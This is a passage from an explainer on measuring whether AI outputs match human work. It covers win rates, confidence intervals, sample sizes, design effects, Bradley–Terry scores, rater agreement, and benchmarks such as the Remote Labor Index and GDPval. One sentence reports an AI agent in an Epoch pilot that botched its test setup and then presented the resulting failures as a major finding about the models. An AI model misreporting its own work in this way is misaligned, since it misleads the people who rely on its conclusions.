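| Not worse by more than 10 points | Lie entirely above 40% | Passes |
| No significant difference | Include 50% | Passes |

A claim that the machine writes better requires it to beat the human. That threshold is too strict for someone who only wants to know whether a cheaper or faster reply will do, so it is more useful to let the machine fall short of the human by a set margin. Medical researchers do the same when they test whether a more convenient drug is at most slightly less effective than the standard one. The margin is difficult to choose. Here, margins of 5 and 10 points lead to opposite verdicts, so the result is meaningful only if the margin is chosen before the votes are in.

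The last threshold in the table, which Hassan and colleagues used for translation, is easier to pass with less evidence. With only 100 comparisons, a model with a 42% win rate would have an interval from roughly 33% to 51%. Because that interval includes 50%, the model would have reached parity by this definition, mainly because the researchers stopped early.

None of these thresholds shows whether a reply is good, because raters only pick the better of two. To set a threshold for usable work, researchers have to ask raters separately whether each reply is usable.

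The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs tried to set such a threshold in the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the collection has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 each. The work includes architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the finished work of a paid professional. One client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone.

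The main result in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human evaluators consider a model's work at least as good as a professional's. The best system reached 2.5% when the index came out. In the 2026 results, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%.

Fable 5's rate is also reported as 16.1%. The Decoder explains that the evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes in 240 projects, so the evaluators seem to have graded the remaining projects. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, which may do better.

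Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models more help, including a second AI agent that criticised the work until the first had improved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. This help belongs in a test of what a client could get by paying for the best available setup, but it makes the new rates hard to compare with the old ones.

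The Center for AI Safety describes its quality threshold as work that a paying client would accept, but the automation rate counts work that is at least as good as the professional's. A client on a tight deadline might accept a floor plan slightly worse than the professional's, and another client might reject both. If the professionals did much better work than their clients needed, the automation rate underestimates how much of the machine's work clients would accept.

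Still, the examples suggest that most failures weren't close. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked low-effort on closer inspection. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. An evaluator who looked only at the picture might have passed the submission. Evaluators therefore have to meet a threshold too, because they need the right software and must know how to use it.

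GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index and 84.9% on GDPval. Both scores count ties as successes, so the pass threshold can't explain a gap that large. The Remote Labor Index includes freelance animation and 3D design, which are very different from the office documents in GDPval, and OpenAI didn't disclose who judged its April scores. It's also unclear whether the Remote Labor Index is blind. Its evaluators compare the AI's work with a designated "gold-standard" deliverable, and the Center for AI Safety doesn't mention hiding which one that is. Evaluators who know may judge the AI's work more strictly.

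Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests for Epoch AI. They expect progress on the tests to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Producing a ring design that a client accepts, for example, doesn't include talking to the customer, writing the brief or noticing that the stone is the wrong shape.

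Bove (2026), in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, reports that AI's work in MIT's study was mostly "minimally sufficient". A minimally sufficient report or email could still lose to one by a good professional, so this finding doesn't contradict a low automation rate.

Epoch AI chose a higher bar, the standard it sets for its own employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch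 would apply to a person's work, short of the 100% needed for Epoch to hand over a task.

A model can average 65% and still fail every task, for example by meeting 13 of 20 criteria on each one, so that score doesn't mean it is two thirds of the way to automation. The missing criteria may also be the hard ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities, a wrong conclusion that meeting the other criteria doesn't make up for.

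In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. It is unclear whether the graders were blind, and Hong and colleagues don't mention blinding in their summary of the October round. These tests are therefore better read as an employer's assessment than as a blind comparison with a human reference.

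The employee standard may also be harsher than it sounds. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these pieces if a person had submitted them, but editors often send back drafts by good employees. A colleague's single unaided attempt, graded on the same criteria by someone who didn't know who wrote it, would be needed to show whether the models fall short of people or only of finished work.

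Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch had begun to automate that step. Removing tasks once a model can do them keeps the test difficult but lowers the average score. If Epoch continues this way, models could take over more of its work while their scores stay around 65%.

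## How are votes turned into a result, and how many are needed?

A rule such as "the whole interval must lie above 45%" gives a clear result only if the interval is narrow, and its width depends on how many votes the researchers collected and how.

The win rate is the average vote, counting a tie as half a win. *PRD* (2023), in which language models judged one another's answers, used the same rule. For the 1,000 invented comparisons, 150 of them ties, the win rate was 47.5%.

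The confidence interval depends on how much single votes vary:

standard error = √((w × (1 − w) − t/4) / n)

95% interval = w ± 1.96 × standard error

Here w is the win rate, t is the share of ties and n is the number of votes. Ties narrow the interval because a tie lies closer to the average than most wins and losses do. In the example, the standard error is 1.46 points and the interval runs from 44.6% to 50.4%. Leaving out t/4 would widen it to 44.4–50.6%, a small error here but a large one when most votes are ties. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found this kind of mistake in the Llama 3 report, which applied the formula for right-or-wrong answers to scores that could also fall between right and wrong.

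### How many votes does it take?

Suppose raters really do prefer the model's replies 55% of the time. With 100 votes, the interval would reach about 10 points in either direction, so it would usually include 50% and the researchers would miss the model's lead. To avoid this, they fix two risks before they start. The usual choices are a 5% chance of announcing a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The 80% is the study's power. Without ties, the number of votes it takes is:

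n = [(1.960 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(w × (1 − w))) / (w − 0.5)]²

The 1.960 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For a true win rate of 55%, n is 783.

| True win rate | Independent votes to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 53% | 2,178 |
| 52% | 4,904 |
| 51% | 19,620 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. At an hour per comparison, which is less than GDPval's experts took, the votes in the last row would take one person about ten years of work.

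Showing that two models have different win rates takes more votes than showing that one model's win rate differs from 50%, because both rates are uncertain. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes a calculator for this case. With the type of formula it uses, distinguishing a model that wins 55% of the time against people from one that wins 50% takes about 1,560 votes per model. Researchers can reduce that number by giving both models the same prompts and analysing the difference prompt by prompt, since a weak human reply helps both models.

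Miller does a similar calculation for ordinary test questions and gets 969 questions for a 3-point gap. That is fewer than the 2,178 votes in the table, mainly because scores with partial credit vary less than votes do. However, the calculation seems to use a variance of 1/9 by mistake. Miller's assumptions give 1/12, which would reduce the number of questions to about 727.

Testing many models also produces false alarms. If seven models were all exactly as good as the human writers, and the tests were independent, there would be a 30% chance that at least one came out significantly better or worse. *evalci* therefore adjusts for every comparison the researchers ran, including any they might not report. Checking the votes every evening and stopping at the first significant result also makes false alarms more likely.

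### Nine votes on one task

All these numbers assume that the votes are independent, and they rarely are. If the human answer to the sourdough question is a joke, almost every rater will choose the model's, and the ninth vote adds little to the first eight. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

effective votes = votes / design effect

Here m is the number of votes per prompt, and r is the correlation between two votes on the same prompt. The correlation is 0 if one vote doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if all votes on a prompt are always the same.

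GDPval collected 1,980 votes on each model, nine per task. If the correlation r between votes on the same task is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, and the 1,980 votes give as much information as about 582 independent ones. The margin of error grows from 2.2 points to 4.1. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons with the professionals. If all the votes were independent, the interval for its losses would run from 50.2% to 54.6%. The correlation widens it to between 48.3% and 56.5%, which includes 50%, so the votes don't clearly show that the model loses more than half the time.

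The value of 0.3 for r is an assumption, but not an extreme one. If a model's chance of winning were spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the tasks, r would be one third. Using a single r for GDPval is also a simplification, because two votes on the same reply probably agree more often than votes on two different replies to the same task.

It may seem odd that good raters make this problem worse. The more consistently raters agree, which researchers often measure with kappa, the higher r tends to be. Nine raters who always agreed would supply nine copies of one vote. Their agreement would be valuable for deciding which reply to that prompt was better, but it wouldn't show how the model does on other prompts. With a fixed number of votes, it is therefore better to spread them over more prompts, as these figures for r = 0.3 show:

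| Prompts | Votes per prompt | Effective votes | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,980 | 1 | 1,980 | 2.2 points |
| 660 | 3 | 1,238 | 2.8 points |
| 220 | 9 | 582 | 4.1 points |
| 66 | 30 | 204 | 6.9 points |

More raters can't make up for too few prompts. With 220 prompts and the same r, the effective number of votes never exceeds 220 / 0.3, or 733, however many people vote. That is still short of the 783 needed to detect a 55% win rate.

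Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, was 3.05 times as large after accounting for the shared passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large, so researchers have to estimate the correction from their own data.

The simplest way to do this is to average the nine votes on each task and treat the 220 averages as the data. Another is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws 220 tasks at random from the original 220, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the win rate. After thousands of draws, the spread of the results gives the interval. The computer has to draw each task with all its votes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason, and cites an estimate that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language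 models are 40 to 60% too small.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated intervals for their grader agreement figures by resampling the grades each reply had received, while keeping the set of replies the same. These intervals show how the figures might change with other grades on the same work, but not how they might change with another 220 tasks.

### The same raters again and again

Votes also come in groups because one rater judges many pairs. Someone who dislikes exclamation marks may vote against the model every time. If 50 people each judge 20 pairs, and two votes by the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and the 1,000 votes give about as much information as 513 independent ones.

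Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used safety and toxicity ratings to study how many ratings it takes to tell two models apart. They simulated one model that reproduced the human ratings and a worse one with 30% of its responses scrambled. In one collection, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. On several measures, 500 ratings were enough when the simulation ignored these batches, but 2,500 were needed when it kept them.

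A new prompt usually improves a win rate more than another vote on an old one, because a win rate depends only on the average. Pandita and colleagues recommend having more people rate each item. Their advice seems to contradict the table above, but several of their measures compare the whole spread of opinion on an item, which a few ratings can't show.

The design effect also applies to panels of automated judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models on whether one sentence followed from another. Their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. Ten human labels were equivalent to roughly four to six independent ones. These correlations are between mistakes, not preferences, but Kohli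 got a similar result of 2.0 independent judges when the nine models chose between pairs of replies.

### Weighting by pair, by post or by price

Researchers also have to decide how much each comparison counts. Suppose ten people answer one question on the baking forum, and the model's reply beats all ten answers. Nine other questions get one human answer each, and the model's reply wins on three of them. The model's win rate is 68% (13 of 19) if every pair counts equally, but 40% (4 of 10) if every question does.

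In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, the study of Community Notes, the machine's win rate was 52.3% when every pair counted equally, but 46.4% (interval 42.8% to 50.1%) when every post counted equally. The 1,020 pairs came from only 606 posts, because some posts had several notes. For the second figure, the researchers divided each pair's weight by the number of pairs on the same post. The machine must have done better on the posts with several pairs.

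Which figure is more useful depends on the question. Weighting by post shows how the machine does on a typical post, while weighting by pair gives posts with many notes more influence. The interval around the 52.3% almost exactly matches the simple formula for 1,020 independent pairs, so it is probably too narrow.

Both figures come from scores that X's algorithm gave each note separately, not from people choosing between two notes. The algorithm based these scores on users' ratings and favoured notes that people who usually disagree both found helpful. The researchers matched machine and human notes on the same post and counted the one with the higher score as the winner. The scores depend partly on timing, because the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. The machine's notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes.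 X also labels notes written by AI, so the ratings weren't blind.

A second analysis came closer to a vote. When a user had rated both notes in a pair, the researchers counted the note with the better rating as that user's choice. The ratings tied in 71.0% of the 21,978 cases, the machine's note did better in 15.8%, and the human's did better in 13.2%. The machine won 54.4% of cases with ties excluded, 51.3% with ties counted as half a win, and 86.8% with ties counted as full wins. Users could only rate a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, so in many of the ties they may still have preferred one note. When the researchers calculated the uncertainty, they allowed for repeated votes by the same user, but apparently not for repeated votes on the same pair, which about 18 users rated on average.

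Researchers can also weight tasks by their economic value. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) credits a model with a task's full dollar value for a win or a tie and nothing for a loss. The paper calls this rule conservative about partial credit, which is true for narrow losses, but a tie earns twice what it would if ties counted as half a win.

Weighting by price also makes the result less precise. The 220 open GDPval tasks range in value from $12.59 to $4,114.20, so the most valuable would count 327 times as much as the least valuable. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of equally weighted tasks by dividing the actual number by 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For GDPval, c is about 1.5, so the 220 weighted tasks are equivalent to 67 equally weighted ones.

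### Putting several models on one scale

Sometimes the models have not all faced the same opponents. Model A may have met only B, and B only C. The Bradley–Terry model fills the gap by giving each of them a score, s, and assuming that only the difference between two scores matters:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

A computer then searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. A 70% win rate means odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, and a gap of 0.85. Elo ratings use a different unit, 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so the same 70% is a gap of about 147 Elo points. Gaps can be added, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A leads C by 1.69 and its predicted win rate against C is 84%, even if nobody has compared the two.

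On the usual Elo scale, Claude Opus 4.8's 121-point lead over GPT-5.5 on the GDPval-AA leaderboard corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. The same change in win rate corresponds to more points when the rate is near 0% or 100%, so a rise from 95% to 99% adds almost 290 points. A few lucky wins can therefore change a model's rating a lot if it loses nearly every comparison. This probably helps to explain why the intervals differ so much in width in *WorkFactory* (2026), which rated models on GDPval-type tasks with an automated judge and resampled whole tasks. The strongest model it trained scored 1,612, with an interval from 1,594 to 1,631. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 661, with an interval from 363 to 792.

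A Bradley–Terry model isn't necessary when every language model faces the same human reply on each prompt. The win rates against that reply are already on a common scale, and a Bradley–Terry score would only express them in another unit. In the second Community Notes analysis, the researchers fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, excluding ties. The machine's lead was 0.178, which converts back to the 54.4% win rate. The Bradley–Terry model becomes useful when the human writers differ. If model A's replies are compared with an experienced baker's and model B's with a beginner's, the two win rates aren't comparable unless someone also compares the baker's replies with the beginner's, or the two models' replies with each other.

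A stable ranking also takes a lot of votes. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* tested how closely rankings from part of its data matched the ranking from all of it, aiming for a correlation of 0.95. Reaching that target took about 200 raters for five speech systems and about 100 for seven. The longer list may have needed fewer raters partly because swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.96 in a list of seven, which still meets the target, but to 0.90 in a list of five. With 200 raters, both lists also needed about 1,000 different sentences.

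### When preferences go round in a circle

Bradley–Terry scores can't represent a cycle, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, if A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's.

Votes can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that three people with different rankings are enough. Suppose three bakers read a short reply A, a thorough reply B and a funny reply C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three replies the same score, so it predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although the winner of each pair actually gets 67% of the votes.

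A single person can also produce a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons, such as length in one and accuracy in the next. Researchers usually treat cycles as noise around one true ranking, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a mixture of several consistent rankings can also produce them. That paper studied choices made by language models, but the example of the bakers shows that the same can happen with people.

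A cycle can make a leaderboard misleading about how models compare with human writers. A model may earn a high rating by beating most other models, yet lose to the human writer. Its direct win rate against the human writer avoids this problem because it uses only comparisons between the two, but like a rating, it can hide groups of raters with opposite tastes.

### Showing that the machine is no worse

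Testing whether the machine is "not worse by more than 5 points" is called a non-inferiority test. It starts from the assumption that the machine's true win rate is 45% or lower, rather than 50% as in an ordinary test. Researchers can reject that assumption if the whole 95% interval lies above 45%.

The two Community Notes results show how this works, although the researchers set no such margin. Weighted by pair, the interval starts at 49.2%, so the machine passes with a 5-point margin. Weighted by post, it starts at 42.8%, so the machine fails. Failing doesn't prove that the machine is worse by 5 points, because the interval includes 50% as well as values below 45%.

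The test needs about as many votes as a test for a difference. If the machine and the human are truly equal, an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin requires about 780 independent votes. If the machine's true win rate is 48%, still within the margin, the same chance requires about 2,160 votes, because 48% is only 3 points above the 45% limit.

A claim that the two are equally good is stricter, since the interval has to stay within the margin on both sides. Weighted by pair, the Community Notes interval ends at 55.3%, just outside the allowed range of 45% to 55%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes both limits in advance when it tests whether a model has changed. It also compares two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference to find. Researchers comparing human and machine replies could run a similar check by pairing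 two human replies and secretly labelling one "machine" at random. If the "machine" won 56% of a large number of these pairs, something would be wrong with the procedure.

Failing to find a difference is much weaker evidence than passing either test. If a model's true win rate is 45% and the researchers collect only 100 independent votes, they have about a one in six chance of finding a significant difference.

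In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians who didn't know the source gave 25 ratings to human answers to difficult medical questions and 75 to machine answers. The median overall score was 4.0 for both, and the difference in scores wasn't significant (p = 0.10). The human answers scored significantly higher on three of the eight separate rating questions, those on reliability, new information and clarity. But the smallest of the eight p-values was 0.010, and a standard correction for testing eight questions multiplies it by eight, to 0.08, which is no longer significant, so the study is compatible with either a real human advantage or none.

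*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, a pilot experiment with blinded clinicians, found "no large differences" between replies from therapists and from a language model. The model was rated slightly higher on empathy and slightly lower on helpfulness. This small study does not establish parity. To do that, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how large a difference in helpfulness would matter to a patient, and then collect enough ratings to rule it out.

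## How far do raters agree with one another and with themselves?

When two raters read the two sourdough replies and pick the same one, they agree, and the share of pairs on which this happens is their agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree on about half the pairs, and kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

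Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If both raters choose each of the two options half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so 71% agreement gives a kappa of (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42.

The kappa of 0.42 for GDPval is only approximate, because its experts could also call a tie, and a third option makes chance agreement less likely. If raters choose the model 40% of the time, a tie 15% and the human 45%, chance agreement is 0.40² + 0.15² + 0.45² = 38.5%, and 71% agreement gives a kappa of 0.53. But GDPval counts a tie as half a win in the 71%, so it probably counted a tie and a win as half an agreement. If chance agreement is calculated the same way, kappa is about 0.4.

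Kappa can be misleading when almost everyone gives the same answer. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should apply a user's known preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was 0 because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which was also 99.5% given how often each annotator accepted a pair. The same can happen when raters prefer a model's replies to weak human ones nearly every time. A low kappa then doesn't mean the raters were careless, so researchers should report the raw agreement and the win rate beside it.

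### How much do raters agree in practice?

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, very close to the 71% example, with a kappa of 0.43. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation but 0.35 for those on the arts.

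The figures for chat replies vary more. Raters in *TaP* (2025) agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs of model replies, even though they could call ties. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three people judged replies in emotional conversations and agreed 57.6% of the time on average. Kappa between two of them was −0.02, slightly worse than chance. These two differed most in age, sex and mental health history, but three raters are too few to tell whether that was the reason.

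Much of the disagreement between raters is over whether a pair is a tie. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of model answers, then dropped one who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the disagreements between any two of the other five, one rater called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68, or about 84% agreement if they chose both options equally often. An older study by Zheng and colleagues, which *MindTailor* (2026) uses for comparison, shows the same pattern, with 63% agreement counting ties and 81% without them. Raters seem to differ partly over how big a difference has to be before it matters. But leaving out ties also leaves out many of the hardest pairs, so the higher figures somewhat overstate agreement.

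All of these raters compared one machine-written text with another. Agreement can be even lower when one of the texts is human-written. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, trained writers had a kappa of 0.41 on writing quality. General readers had a kappa of 0.08, which corresponds to about 54% agreement if they chose each side equally often. The researchers expected low agreement among general readers because their tastes are diverse.

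The overall result can be clear even when agreement is low. If 1,000 readers each independently chose the machine's text 57% of the time, its lead would be very unlikely to be due to chance, yet any two readers would agree only 51% of the time. Careful raters can also disagree often. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli and colleagues found kappas between 0.13 and 0.32 among professional translators, even though the translators caught 162 of the 168 deliberately spoiled items. Läubli and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the high quality of the machine translations, which made the choice difficult, and to the lack of guidelines on how serious each kind of error was.

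Agreement rates were similar when OpenAI began to train its models on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. So the screening didn't produce higher agreement, although OpenAI was testing for skill and may not have wanted labellers who were alike.

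### Asking the same rater twice

Agreement between raters doesn't show why they disagree. A model can win exactly half its comparisons for very different reasons:

| Why the win rate is 50% | Two raters agree | One rater agrees with their earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater is guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Half the raters always prefer the machine's reply, half always the human's | 50% | 100% |
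| Everyone prefers the machine's reply on the same half of the prompts | 100% | 100% |

Researchers can tell the first two cases apart only by showing some raters the same pair again. They seldom do this, because a repeat adds little to the precision of the win rate.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two machine replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one reply used stored facts about the person. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases, or 68%. When they had first called a reply "much better", they chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, chance could explain that gap. Some of the changes may also have been only to "about the same".

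In a much larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, and 404 people completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice in 6–20% of their answers to a repeated pair. They changed their answers more often on pairs with more trade-offs, for example between years on the waiting list and years of life gained. These figures are not directly comparable with the 68% above because they measure departures from a person's usual answer. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), so on the hardest pairs the participants were about as changeable as the ChatGPT users.

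In *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation*, Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) measured both kinds of agreement. They had judges rank several translations of a sentence, broke the rankings into pairs, and repeated some of the pairs. Averaged over 12 language directions, kappa was 0.36 between judges and 0.53 between a judge's own two answers. Perfect consistency would be 1, so the judges fell 0.64 short with each other and 0.47 short with themselves. By this rough calculation, inconsistency within each judge accounts for nearly three quarters of the disagreement between judges, and differences between them account for the rest. If judges remembered their first answers, they would have looked more consistent than they were, and the true share would be even higher.

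A rater's reading behaviour can help predict whether they will disagree with others. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between two replies at least twice disagreed with others more often, probably because they were undecided, while those who re-read the text agreed more often.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found extreme cases of raters disagreeing with themselves on a scale from 0 to 100. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The greeting gives a rater almost nothing to judge, and the neutral answer can seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Ghafouri and colleagues chose these examples because the scores differed by at least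 15 points, so the examples don't show how common such inconsistency is.

A changed choice may also be an improvement. People in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) often revised their ratings of a chatbot's reply after acting on it, especially for accuracy and relevance. A baker who liked the detailed sourdough reply may think less of it after following it and finding that the starter has died.

### How predictable is one person's choice?

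Nobody can perfectly predict the choices of raters who sometimes disagree with themselves. The research-report study used the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for a model that learns to predict their choices, but the real limit can be higher. If 82% of experts favoured one of the two reports in every pair, two experts would agree about 70% of the time, but a program that always picked the favourite would match an expert's choice 82% of the time. Agreement and the best possible score would be equal only if the experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others.

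Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a much larger attempt to predict people's choices. Prolific sells access to raters and runs HUMAINE as a continuing study. Each participant talks to two unnamed models about anything they like, then picks a winner overall and on four qualities such as communication style. By June 2026 the current run included 116,536 conversations with 51 models and 50,769 votes with a clear winner, from 23,707 people in Britain and the United States.

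Prolific tried to predict the winner from measurable features of the conversations, such as their length, hedging and quality as scored by a language model. Accuracy levelled off at about 66%. Having a language model compare the two conversations directly changed accuracy by only about a point, even when the model was given the same person's explanations of earlier choices. Prolific also showed a model people's choices, had it explain them, and turned the explanations into new features. When Prolific scored those features without revealing the winner, accuracy fell by 1.4 points, so the explanations had mostly depended on knowing the winner.

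Prolific's programs have so far predicted at most 66% of participants' choices. The company acknowledges that the rest could reflect a real pattern the programs missed or people's own inconsistency, and that it hasn't run the repeat study that would separate the two. Because participants held their own conversations, two people never judged the same pair, so HUMAINE can't measure agreement between raters directly. Prolific also points out that a single general impression accounts for 65% of the variation in its ratings, and thinks the match with 66% is probably not a coincidence. It may well be, because the two percentages are on different scales. Guessing gets 50% of choices right but explains none of the variation.

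Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the variation in how people judged, such as whether they found the winner better at everything or chose it despite a weakness. Individual habits mattered more. People who had judged in a particular way were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance would predict to do so again.

The 1% can be correct even though age was the main demographic dividing line in an earlier HUMAINE paper, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), and a model's rank in that paper could shift substantially between age groups. If 52% of younger people and 48% of older people prefer model A to model B, knowing someone's age barely helps to predict their vote, but the two groups rank the models in opposite order.

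Prolific has a commercial interest in the finding that software can't predict people's choices. The weak effect of demographics helps its business less, because it recruits demographically balanced groups, but it now plans to measure participants' psychology and attitudes instead.

### What does a majority vote repair?

Researchers often ask several people about each pair and keep the choice of the majority. This works well against random mistakes. If each of three raters independently picks the better reply 70% of the time, the majority is right with a probability of:

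0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The first term is the chance that all three raters are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. With nine raters, the majority is right 90% of the time.

That depends on every pair being equally hard and every mistake being independent. Suppose instead that one pair in five contains a trap, such as a confident reply with a mistake that most people miss. Raters get 80% of the ordinary pairs right but only 30% of the traps, so each rater is still right 70% of the time overall:

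| Raters per pair | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, one pair in five a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |

In the last column, the majority never exceeds 80%, because adding raters makes it more certain to fall for the traps. Flattery may work like a mild trap, since Prolific found that its participants were slightly more likely to choose the more flattering of two models. A larger crowd would have the same bias.

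Some data suggest that taking a majority vote among raters brings a modest benefit. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, single labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers did so 77% of the time. If the researchers had always been right and the labellers had made mistakes independently, the majority would have agreed with the researchers 81% of the time. But the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so their judgments were an unreliable standard.

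When raters disagree because of taste rather than error, a majority vote exaggerates the preference for the more popular reply. Suppose 60% of bakers always want the short, friendly sourdough reply and 40% always want the full instructions. A panel of nine bakers picked at random will choose the short reply 73% of the time, and a panel of 99 will choose it 98% of the time. If researchers store only the verdicts of large panels, a reply that 60% of bakers prefer will appear to win almost every time. Counting the individual votes gives about 60% whatever the size of the panel.

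Adding raters of the same kind also can't show what another kind of rater would have chosen. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined pairs of model replies that two crowdworkers and two experts had each judged. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where both groups were unanimous, the groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Rater error alone could produce a similar rate, which weakens this as evidence that experts and crowdworkers judge differently. If four equally skilled raters each picked the better reply 80% of the time and were split at random into two groups of two, the groups would name opposite winners in about 11% of the cases where both were unanimous.

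Jha found that switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' overall win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, but Jha calculates that similar shifts would have an 86% chance of changing the rank of at least one model in a list of ten. In a comparison with human replies, a shift of two or three points could decide whether a model meets a narrow parity margin.

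Translation offers clearer signs that groups of raters differ. In one language direction tested in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), two professional translators had a kappa of 0.32 with each other but only 0.11 and 0.13 with a rater who wasn't a translator. Only three people took part, but the pattern is consistent with translators sharing a standard that other readers don't.

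### Is disagreement noise or taste?

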